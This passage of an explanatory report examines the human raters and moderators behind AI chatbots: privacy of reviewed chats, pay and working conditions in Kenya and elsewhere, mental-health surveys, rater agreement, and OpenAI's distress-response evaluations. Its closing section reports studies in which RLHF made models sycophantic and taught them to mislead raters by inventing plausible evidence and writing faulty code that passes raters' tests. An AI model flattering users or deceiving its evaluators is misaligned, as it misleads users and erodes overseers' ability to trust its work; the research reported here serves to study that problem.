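Anthropic and Google also use human readers. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that people read chats from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and said it removes account identifiers first. Its notice on model training says that human reviewers judge the model's answers on quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Whatever the user chooses, Anthropic may still use conversations flagged by its safety classifiers to improve its safety models and enforce its rules, according to its privacy FAQ. Google displays a line in its chatbot, Gemini, saying that people review some saved chats. This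 informs users more directly than a help article because they can see it in the product itself.

Under European law, a company that decides how to use people's personal data is a "controller" and must tell them who will receive the data. OpenAI might argue that it has no such duty here, because the contractors receive conversations without names and cannot tell who wrote them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this kind of argument in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The case concerned an EU banking agency that had passed people's comments to a consultancy under code numbers instead of names. The court held that the duty to inform people applies when the controller collects the data, and that it must be assessed from the controller's point of view. OpenAI knows which account a conversation came from, so it cannot rely on a contractor not knowing.

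Constantin goes a little too far in concluding that Europe has settled the part that matters. The ruling interpreted the data protection rules for EU institutions, although the rules for companies have very similar wording. More importantly, it did not decide whether a passage in a help article is clear and prominent enough, which is likely to be the main dispute in OpenAI's case.

### Two labour markets

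Rating a chatbot's answers can be well paid, but it can also resemble factory work. Google uses thousands of contract workers at GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, to rate and moderate the output of Gemini and of the AI summaries in its search engine. It also buys rating services from the consultancy Accenture, and used to buy them from Appen, a data-labelling company. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* reproduces part of the Guardian's 2025 report on the GlobalLogic workers. One rater, Sawyer, said she had to complete dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each, and that the pressure had given her panic attacks.

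The Guardian interviewed ten current and former employees, a tiny fraction of the workforce. Their accounts are enough to establish that GlobalLogic imposed a ten-minute limit on some tasks, because an employer sets such a limit for a whole team, but ten people are too few to estimate how many raters have panic attacks. Perrigo interviewed four of the Sama labellers, about one in nine, and could compare their accounts with payslips, so his picture of that small project is more complete.

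Other companies reach raters through online platforms. Outlier, a platform owned by the San Francisco company Scale AI, pays people by the hour to label data, write test prompts and grade the accuracy and grammar of answers. Harvard's Nieman Lab found that Outlier's workers included journalists, some with more than ten years' experience. Scale AI's customers include OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

Besides selling the work of experienced journalists, Scale AI ran Remotasks, a platform popular with young unemployed people in Kenya, who worked on different terms. Remotasks paid them by the task, and some said it closed their accounts just before payday, according to Citizen Digital. It left Kenya in March 2024.

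The table compares the main accounts. A dash means that no pay figure appears in the account discussed above.

| Workforce | Workers | Pay | Pace and job security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, for OpenAI (2021–22) | About three dozen labellers in Kenya, including at least one graduate | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax; Sama's figure is $1.46 to $3.74 | 150 to 250 texts a shift, or 70 according to Sama; work ended eight months early |
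| Remotasks (in Kenya until March 2024) | Many young, unemployed or low-paid Kenyans | By the task | Some workers said their accounts closed before payday |
| GlobalLogic, for Google (2025) | Thousands of raters | – | Ten minutes a task, dozens of tasks a day |
| Outlier | Remote workers, including experienced journalists | By the hour | Platform work, often for clients elsewhere in the AI industry |
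| Project Lily, for OpenAI (2026) | Hundreds of contractors | More than $50 an hour | Repetitive work under changing rules |
| The chatbot job in *I Work in Hollywood* | A television worker with a Cambridge degree | $52 an hour | Background check, detailed rule book, helpers on a video call |

A Project Lily rater earns about 35 times as much per hour as the best-paid agent at Sama did. The ratio exaggerates the difference in living standards, because prices are lower in Kenya, the Sama figure is after tax, and the two figures are more than four years apart. The gap is still very large, and the lower-paid workers had the more unpleasant job. The Kenyan labellers read descriptions of torture and child abuse, while the Project Lily guides are largely about tone.

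Qualifications explain only part of the difference in pay. Companies may pay more for a native speaker who can detect condescension, and expert knowledge is expensive anywhere. But Mathenge and Wambalo also had degrees, and the person who described Project Lily as rote did not think it needed rare skills. Workers' locations and other job options probably matter more. An experienced television writer can refuse $5 an hour more easily than a graduate in Nairobi who is supporting a family.

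Many of the better-paid workers are also contractors, so better pay does not bring a secure job. The Kenyan civil rights activist Nerima Wako-Ojiwa told *60 Minutes* that some contracts at the insecure end of the market last a month, a week or only a few days. Short contracts make complaining risky, because an employer can respond to a complaint by letting the contract run out instead of dismissing the worker.

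All four workers Perrigo interviewed asked him not to name them because they feared for their livelihoods. Mathenge gave his name publicly in May 2023, when he joined 150 African workers in voting to form a union, as TIME later reported. His work on the OpenAI project had ended more than a year earlier.

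## Health surveys and labour studies: what the work does to the workers

Workers' testimony cannot show how often the job harms people. Psychologists have tried to measure this among social media moderators, many of whom see images and videos of real violence. None of the surveys below covers people who read chatbot conversations.

### What the surveys found

Ruth Spence, a trauma researcher at Middlesex University in London, ran several of the main studies with colleagues. In a qualitative study, *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, they compared moderators to other professionals who deal with traumatic material. These workers risk burnout, compassion fatigue (a reduced ability to empathise) and vicarious trauma, which can change how people see themselves and the world.

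For the survey *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, the team recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass on the survey link. Participants completed the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire on distress over the past week, scored from 0 to 40. Of the 188 who finished it, 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, repeated the survey at one company that moderates for the entertainment industry. Of the company's roughly 200 moderators, 160 took part, and 24.4% of those scored in the moderate-to-severe range. The average score was 10.7, compared with 4.7 for adults in a general population study. The comparison is loose because most of the moderators were men and most worked in Asia.

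The best clinical evidence comes from *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. It also studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area alongside 26 data labellers and technical support workers, who worked similar hours for similar pay but did not expect to see disturbing material. Trained interviewers assessed both Seattle groups for conditions including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories, flashbacks and avoidance.

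| Study | Moderators | Share above the threshold | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* | 188, recruited online | 34.6% with moderate-to-severe distress | None |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 at one company | 24.4% with moderate-to-severe distress | 17.2% of students in another study |
| Gauthier and colleagues, international | 166 | Questionnaires: 25.9% with probable PTSD, 48.5% with probable depression | None |
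| Gauthier and colleagues, Seattle | 19 | Questionnaires: 26.3% with probable PTSD, 42.1% with probable depression. Interviews: 1 of 19 with PTSD, 3 of 19 with a mood disorder | 26 other technology workers. Questionnaires: 15.4% and 30.8%. Interviews: none with either |

In Seattle, five of the 19 moderators (26%) scored above the questionnaire's threshold for PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. Questionnaires are useful for finding people who may need help, but "26% probable PTSD" does not mean that 26% have PTSD.

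The interviewers also rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe than the other workers'. The difference looks very large statistically, but part of it comes from the method. Interviewers rated symptoms only if someone had experienced an event that counts as traumatic under the diagnostic rules, which include disturbing material seen at work. All 19 moderators qualified, but only one of the 26 other workers did, so the other 25 automatically scored zero.

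The results on depression are harder to explain away. Eleven of the 19 moderators had a history of major depression, compared with seven of the 26 other workers, though some of those episodes may have come before the job. Three months later, the two groups no longer differed significantly in depression. Moderators were less likely than the other workers to drink at hazardous levels (10.5% against 38.5%).

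### Why the cause is hard to establish

Workers who are distressed may be more willing to answer a survey about distress. Suppose 200 of 1,000 moderators are seriously distressed. If half of them respond, but only a quarter of the other 800 do, 100 of the 300 respondents will be distressed, a rate of 33% when the true rate is 20%. Surveys can also underestimate distress, because the people whom the work harmed most may have quit.

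Spence and DeMarco's 80% response rate largely avoided the first problem. Even if all of the roughly 40 people who did not respond were healthy, about 20% of the company's moderators would be in the moderate-to-severe range, and the figure would be about 40% if all of them were distressed. The survey is good evidence that distress was common at this company, but it doesn't show whether moderation caused it. Some moderators may have been distressed before they started, and long shifts or low pay can also cause distress.

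In both CORE-10 surveys, moderators who saw distressing material daily scored worse than those who saw it less than once a month. The material could be causing the distress, but people who are already anxious may also find more of the same material distressing and so report more exposure. In the earlier survey, the link with exposure was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work, and guilt about taking breaks. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link with daily hours of distressing content, but most of their participants saw four hours or less, which made a link difficult to detect.

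A stronger study would measure workers' health before their first day and follow them for years, including those who leave. *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025), a paper on designing better software for moderators, notes that few long-term studies of any kind exist.

One of the few such studies is *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025). It followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that also employs the researchers. The moderators had access to the firm's resilience training. Over about a year in the job, their average secondary traumatic stress (trauma symptoms that come from other people's suffering) barely changed, while burnout rose slightly.

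This is mildly reassuring, but TaskUs screens applicants for resilience, there was no control group, and people had worked there for an average of two months before the first survey. Only 131 of the 311 provided data at the third stage. The other 180 may have left, started too late or declined to answer. The published averages imply that their burnout score was about 19.4 at the second stage, compared with 17.7 for the 131 who remained, so the later results describe a group that was already doing somewhat better.

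### The diagnoses in Kenya

Former Facebook moderators in Nairobi are suing Meta, which owns Facebook, and Sama, the outsourcing firm that also labelled text for OpenAI. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, diagnosed more than 140 of them with PTSD and other conditions. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* lists the other conditions as generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder. The moderators' lawyers filed his reports with the employment court on 4 December 2024, according to Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*.

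The case has 185 petitioners, according to BHRRC, an organisation that tracks companies' human rights records. In an affidavit, Kanyanya said many of those he examined were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped moderating.

A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence of illness than a questionnaire, and the delay makes it less likely that he was seeing a brief reaction. But the diagnoses cannot show how common PTSD is among moderators, because he examined only people who were suing. They had also lost their jobs, which can cause depression by itself. The contrast with Seattle, where interviewers found one case among 19 moderators, probably reflects both this selection and differences in conditions. Most of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year.

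Meta argued that a Kenyan labour court had no power over a foreign company and that it did not employ the moderators. A judge rejected the jurisdiction argument in April 2023. Moderators from other countries are asking for 140 million shillings each (roughly $1 million) and a declaration that their recruitment was human trafficking, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the dispute was still going on in mid-November 2026. The diagnoses are evidence from one side until a court rules on them.

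In one of at least two related cases, Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook for Sama, says that job advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and gave no warning of disturbing content. Sama denies his allegations, and BHRRC lists the case as ongoing. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings.

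Facebook paid $52 million in 2020 to settle claims by American moderators who had developed PTSD, according to Outsource Accelerator's *Content moderators sue Facebook, Sama over work trauma*. A settlement does not establish the cause of anyone's illness, but a Spanish court has ruled that work had caused one moderator's condition.

### From videos to chats

Text can plausibly harm the people who review it, even without images or sound, because readers form their own pictures. Most of the moderators in Gauthier and colleagues' samples reviewed material involving pornography, terrorism and child abuse. In the international sample, people who had experienced trauma and habitually thought in vivid images reported more severe PTSD symptoms. All four of the Sama labellers whom Perrigo interviewed said that the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

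Reviewing live chats could also be stressful in ways that moderating posts is not. A reviewer may follow one desperate person through weeks of messages, decide whether to alert someone, and never learn what happened. A closer comparison than Facebook moderators may be emergency dispatchers, who also hear from people in danger and have to act quickly.

The health findings therefore apply best to labellers of graphic text and to the small teams that review conversations about suicide or violence. They apply much less to Project Lily's raters, who mostly judge tone. Applying the percentages to either group would be unwise.

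### Warnings for crowdworkers

Some safety labelling goes to crowdworkers, who choose small paid tasks on websites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. They also do red teaming, which can mean pretending to be an abuser or a would-be terrorist. They may have no manager, colleagues or company counsellor.

*Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 people in universities and industry who design labelling and moderation tasks. It opens with a composite case in which a worker accepts a job labelling emotions in online chats and finds messages to a suicide hotline. The designers had no shared standard for warning workers. They relied on their own sense of what was upsetting, and often learned of harm only from indirect signs after workers had finished. Many also thought warnings could reduce the quality of the data.

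In a companion study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what a better system would look like. They held separate hour-long sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives, and showed them mock-ups of warnings of varying detail and options ranging from no opt-out to filters for particular subjects. Workers wanted specific warnings and a real choice. Designers feared that detailed warnings would put people off, while platforms wanted to protect workers without intervening too much or losing participants.

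Both studies cover people's experiences and preferences, so they cannot show whether warnings prevent harm. A warning is also less useful to someone who cannot afford to decline the task. The designers have some reason to worry about quality, because if people with experience of self-harm filter out the subject, the remaining labellers may be worse at recognising how others talk about it. But workers who are distressed by a task they accepted without knowing what it involved are unlikely to label reliably either.

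### What might protect people

Blurring images has some of the best experimental support as a way to protect moderators. Savio and colleagues summarise several studies in which blurring or filtering images reduced negative feelings without slowing the work. Blurring doesn't work for text, because moderators have to read it to judge it. A model could summarise a conversation instead, but the summary might leave out the detail that shows whether someone is in danger.

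Other simple techniques have done less well. When researchers showed moderators cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, experienced moderators reported more stress. Some websites advise people to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. In a simulation with 202 crowdworkers, *No evidence of protection* (2026) found that imagining the glass did not reduce psychological harm.

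The evidence on counselling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used a wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who did not, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general distress or wellbeing. Middlesex University's press release on the survey, *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content* (2025), makes the broader claim that a wellbeing service "made a real difference" to moderators' mental health. An earlier survey, *Content moderator coping strategies*, also found no link between such services and lower distress, but it did find a link between support from colleagues and lower distress.

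These comparisons could hide a real benefit, because people who feel worse have more reason to see a counsellor. Worries about confidentiality may also stop some workers from speaking openly with the counsellor. About 31% of Spence and DeMarco's participants had at least some concern about confidentiality, and those people were more distressed. The four Sama labellers told Perrigo that counselling sessions were rare because of the pressure to be productive. Workers in Kenya may also find little help outside the company, since the country has 0.2 mental health professionals per 100,000 people, according to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025).

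Limits on daily exposure make sense because frequent exposure is linked to distress, and many employers already seem to have them. But the surveys only compare people who happened to see different amounts, so they cannot show where the limit should be. Even less evidence supports opt-outs.

Automation reduces how much people have to read, but it may also make what remains more disturbing. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 flagged conversations a week. If 10% of the flags are correct, about 30 of those conversations will involve a real case. If a better classifier raises that share to 30%, the reviewer will read about 90 real cases in the same number of hours. Better software therefore protects reviewers only if the company gives them some of the time saved as breaks or other work.

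### Contracts, unions and the law

Workers who want to challenge these conditions first need to know what their contracts say. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) used European data protection law to find out the terms. The law lets people request a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the company normally has a month to reply. It can also protect people outside Europe if their employer processes data that flows into or out of the EU.

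Moderators in Kenya and Nigeria used such requests to obtain employment contracts and non-disclosure agreements that their employers had never given them. The contracts did not describe what the job would involve, and the agreements tightly restricted what workers could say about it. The audit covers only four cases, but it relies on documents from the companies themselves rather than on anyone's memory. Richard Mathenge, the former Sama labeller, co-wrote the audit.

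The African Content Moderators Union, which grew out of the 2023 vote that Mathenge joined, was a partner in the audit. Its founding members worked for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, according to BHRRC. Its power is limited because contracts are short and outsourcing firms have less of a public reputation to protect than their clients. A union can bargain with Sama, but the work depended on Meta. In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

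Outside scrutiny has had some effect. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues visited three Sama sites in Kenya and Uganda for Fairwork, a project that grades employers. *The poverty of ethical AI* (2023) reports that they found low wages, insecure contracts and strict discipline. Sama then made 24 policy changes, and its Fairwork score rose from 0 to 5 out of 10. The score fell to 3 at the next evaluation, in 2024/25.

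Muldoon and colleagues argue that suppliers will keep competing on cost unless clients, or laws that bind clients, require minimum standards. Existing rules leave large gaps. The EU's directive on platform work, for example, does little for someone employed by an outsourcing firm in Nairobi. AI companies also volunteer little information. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models, and interviewed developers. They concluded that only developers can report authoritatively on moderation labour, and that developers give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or comply with a rule.

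### Do bad conditions produce bad decisions?

Some moderators handle up to 1,000 items a shift, which leaves less than 30 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. That may be enough time to recognise obvious spam, but not to assess a long conversation in which someone might be hinting at suicide. High turnover also means more of the staff are still learning the rules.

Fear of dismissal could also distort workers' judgement. Outsourcing firms may cut the pay of workers who miss accuracy targets, or dismiss them, and they tend to give a quality analyst's opinion more weight than a moderator's. A worker who disagrees with the analyst then has an incentive to predict the analyst's answer instead of giving an honest one. The company might take the resulting high agreement as evidence that its labels were accurate, even if both people were wrong.

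So far, this link rests mostly on argument. The health surveys above did not compare workers' distress, quotas or job security with the accuracy of their decisions. The closest result is that a third of Spence and DeMarco's participants thought the wellbeing service made them more productive, but that is only their own impression, and it concerns how much work they did as much as how carefully they did it. An outsourcing firm could test the link by giving randomly chosen teams a lower quota and adding conversations that experts had already judged to every team's queue. If the teams with lower quotas made fewer mistakes, the firm would learn how much accuracy it was giving up to save money.

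## Experiments on human judgement: how reliable the labels are

An experiment like that needs correct verdicts to compare the moderators' decisions with, but even careful, well-qualified people often disagree about which verdict is correct on questions of safety.

### OpenAI's October 2025 study

In October 2025, OpenAI reported how ChatGPT responds to people in distress and how a recent update had changed its answers. The study covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

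OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with this work. Some rated answers, while others wrote ideal answers or gave general advice. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that all 170 reviewed answers, but OpenAI lists rating as one of several tasks.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
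|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Number of users, if 800 million use ChatGPT each week | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Estimated fall in poor answers in live use, compared with the August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in poor answers according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% (677 answers) | 52% (630 answers) | 42% (507 answers) |
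| Good answers in automated tests, before and after the update | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

The head counts come from Platformer. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so adding the three groups would count them more than once. A "poor answer" is one that does not fully comply with OpenAI's description of what ChatGPT should do, so it can be anything from clumsy to dangerous.

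OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that a small change in how it measures them can change these estimates a lot. The figures may also change as definitions improve and the user population shifts, so later measurements may not be comparable. OpenAI also notes that the test conversations were deliberately difficult, so their failure rates don't represent ordinary use.

The three sets of improvements also have different starting points. The clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, and still found smaller improvements than OpenAI estimated for live use, perhaps because they saw only difficult cases. Their results are also relative, so a 52% fall could mean a drop from 40 poor answers in every 100 to 19, or from four to two.

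The largest improvement, from 27% to 92%, needs the most caution. Models graded these tests, which OpenAI built around cases that its existing models handled badly. If two versions of a chatbot are equally good and each fails a random tenth of all prompts, the new version will pass about 90% of a test made from the prompts the old one failed. This effect probably explains only part of the rise, since the clinicians and the live estimates also point to real improvement. MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that a lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a newer ChatGPT model significantly better in simulated mental health crises. But on the difficult prompts about instructions for self-harm, the updated model still produced prohibited content 11% of the time.

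Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, called the company's figures a "great first step" in a New York Times essay, but objected that OpenAI had published them "without comparison to rates from the past few months", as Tangermann reports in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. He challenged the company to "Prove it." In the essay's reprint, DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he proposes regular reports, perhaps every quarter, like those that YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters.

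Adler is right that a single set of figures cannot show whether fewer users are in distress than before. His objection applies less to the results on ChatGPT's answers, for which OpenAI did publish comparisons. Repeated figures on users would also be hard to interpret, since the share in distress could fall simply because millions of people had joined to get help with spreadsheets. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests that simulate long conversations, but gave no new estimates of how many users show signs of distress.

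Some mental health professionals think OpenAI may be understating the risk. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarises interviews in which they pointed out that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. This suggests that a chatbot that agrees with everything could harm many more people than the weekly figure of 0.07% implies. The two figures are not directly comparable, though, since most people who are prone to delusions will not show signs of an emergency in a given week.

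OpenAI has since made the tests for mental health and emotional reliance part of its review before each release, according to its *GPT-5 System Card Addendum*. Outsiders still know little about the test questions. Writing about the GPT-5.1 release, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison complained that the company gives "vanishingly little detail" beyond the names of the categories (Willison, 2025).

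### What 74% agreement is worth

OpenAI described its clinicians' agreement of 71% to 77% as fair. How good that level of agreement is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance, which depends on how common undesirable answers were.

Suppose two clinicians grade the same 100 answers, with these results:

| | Second clinician: undesirable | Second clinician: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
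| First clinician: undesirable | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| First clinician: acceptable | 13 | 67 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two labellers agree on 74 of the 100 answers. But if each had marked 20 answers as undesirable at random, they would on average have both marked 4 (20% × 20%) and both accepted 64 (80% × 80%), agreeing on 68 by chance alone.

Chance-corrected agreement measures how far people get from that level towards perfect agreement:

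(actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (100% − chance agreement)

The score here is 6 ÷ 32, or 0.19, which is poor. If each clinician had marked half the answers as undesirable, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 74% agreement would have given a score of 0.48.

The raw agreement percentage looks high in the first case because neither clinician objected to 67 of the answers. The 33 answers that at least one clinician objected to matter most for safety work, and both clinicians objected to only seven of those.

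This version of the measure is called Cohen's kappa. Krippendorff's alpha, which several of the studies below use, follows the same idea but allows for more than two raters. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative score means people disagree more than they would by chance. Researchers often want a score of at least 0.67 or 0.70 before they rely on a set of ratings.

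OpenAI didn't publish the share of answers that clinicians judged undesirable, so readers can't correct its published percentages. Because the test cases were difficult, undesirable answers were probably fairly common, and the corrected figure may be closer to 0.48 than to 0.19, though either would fall short of the usual standard.

### From contractors to a crowd

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) also reported agreement in the low seventies. The paper describes InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a test of how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences and how well they could spot harmful text. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt.

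These raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had taken no screening test and whose ratings OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3% of the time. Careful selection therefore did not increase agreement, although it may have improved the judgements.

OpenAI also learned that some questions were too vague. It first asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because they had to speculate about how someone would use the text. It then asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. The instructions could also change how raters judged an answer. During training, OpenAI prioritised helpfulness over avoiding harm when the two conflicted, but in the final evaluation it told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

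Researchers can settle disagreements between raters by majority vote. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, individual raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority verdict of three raters did so 77% of the time. Voting corrects occasional slips, because two people rarely make the same one, but it doesn't help when most of the raters share an opinion that differs from the researchers'.

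*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) shows how large such differences can be. The researchers asked 123 Americans of different ages and ethnic groups to rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 verdicts on each conversation. A rater's verdict counted as "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions on subjects such as harmful content, bias and misinformation.

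Safety specialists at the company also labelled every conversation, and the crowd's majority verdict differed from theirs in 34% of cases. The specialists chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe" in 30% of all conversations, while the reverse happened in only 4%. With 104 people voting, random mistakes should mostly cancel out, so this lopsided gap suggests that the two groups had different standards. The specialists write the guidelines for raters, and may have noticed breaches that the crowd missed or did not mind. If a company replaced its specialists with a crowd, its classifier would be more permissive, however many people it hired.

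Agreement also varied with the raters' backgrounds, but the pattern depended on the measure. Latino raters had the highest agreement by the reliability score, while white raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues found that some characteristics affected people's views of safety more than others. They warn that they could not fully separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes and badly designed questions. Their results are a good reason to record raters' backgrounds, but don't show that a rater's ethnicity predicts their verdict on a particular chat.

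### Two panels of clinicians

Professional training might be expected to narrow these differences. Two studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite results.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 answers from four models. The researchers had written the users' messages, which covered conditions such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

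Only about 27% of the variation in the psychiatrists' scores came from differences between the answers. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. Reliability was poor on every quality, and worst on whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, where Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 answers that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

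Interviews showed that the scores differed because the psychiatrists used different criteria. The strict psychiatrist gave a high score only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot did not claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. A company that averaged a 2 and a 4 would train its model towards a 3, a score that neither psychiatrist would have given.

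Worryingly, the psychiatrists also disagreed more about answers on suicide than about those on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though the difference was modest. The average deviation was 0.60 points on suicidal thoughts and 0.46 on ADHD. Reliability scores also tend to be low when most of the answers are of similar quality, because there is little real difference for raters to detect. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof, meaning that it shows trained experts can disagree this much. The panel had only three members, all trained in the United States, so the result cannot establish how often experts disagree to this degree.

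*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found much better agreement. Six clinicians at Spring Health, a mental health company that also employed most of the researchers, rated 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users at varying risk of suicide, with three clinicians reading each conversation. The chance-corrected score was 0.77, and all three gave the same verdict about 75% of the time.

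Their task was more concrete than scoring empathy. They filled in a form of 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked at least one direct question about suicidal thoughts. They trained beforehand and received feedback after each set of 30 conversations. They also saw whole conversations, whereas the psychiatrists in Jafari's study saw single answers.

The form already answered some of the questions the psychiatrists had disagreed on. Under its rules, a chatbot that never reminds the user it is an AI is "suboptimal", with low potential for harm. Clinicians who followed the form could agree on this rating even if they thought the omission was serious. As with the labelling guides described earlier, agreement shows only that people can apply the rule consistently.

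Even with this much guidance, the most common disagreement between two clinicians was a rating of "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. They disagreed most often about whether the chatbot had properly guided the user to human help.

Reviewers of live chats have a harder task, because they must judge the danger to the person as well as the quality of the reply. Bentley and colleagues' clinicians also estimated each simulated user's risk of suicide. In 72% of cases, their estimates matched the level the researchers had intended, and 53 of the 59 mismatches were too low. Some mismatches may have occurred because the simulated users didn't convey the intended risk. But suicide is difficult to predict even in person. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement did only slightly better than chance. Reviewers can act on visible signs in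 a conversation, but they can't be expected to know what a user will do next.

### Answers that please and answers that persuade

Random disagreement makes training less efficient. A preference that many raters share is more dangerous, because the model learns it.

Suppose raters see two equally accurate answers, one of which flatters the user, and 60% choose the flattering one. In InstructGPT's method, the difference between two answers' reward scores represents the log odds that a rater would prefer one to the other. Odds of 60 to 40 give the flattering answer an advantage of about 0.4. That answer therefore always scores higher, even though 40% of raters preferred the other one, and training can turn the raters' mild preference into a habit in the model. OpenAI added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which limits this effect but does not remove it.

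Researchers call this fault sycophancy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues as evidence that people approve flawed answers that are sycophantic, and that a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic.

In a Stanford experiment in 2025, more than 1,000 volunteers discussed real and hypothetical situations with chatbots, some of which researchers had made less agreeable. People who received flattering answers felt more justified in what they had done and were less willing to make up after an argument, according to a Guardian account quoted by Platformer. They also rated those answers higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to say they would use it again. A company that trained on such ratings would reward answers that made people less likely to repair their relationships.

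Raters can also fail to notice that an answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes this worse. For one task, they trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its choice, then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. For another, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check a program. Both tasks had known correct answers, so the researchers could count the raters' mistakes. The raters earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

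RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. The false approval rates below are for questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, reward based on general user preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
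| Reading questions, reward based on ratings of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained with a reward based on ratings of the reading task, raters misjudged 58.5% of its answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing. The raters were not being lazy, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the post-training programs and wrote slightly more tests.

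The trained models had become better at defending mistakes. They invented more plausible evidence, contradicted themselves less and wrote faulty programs that still passed the raters' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for answers that were actually correct, it misled people far less often. This suggests the main problem was the flawed reward, not training itself.

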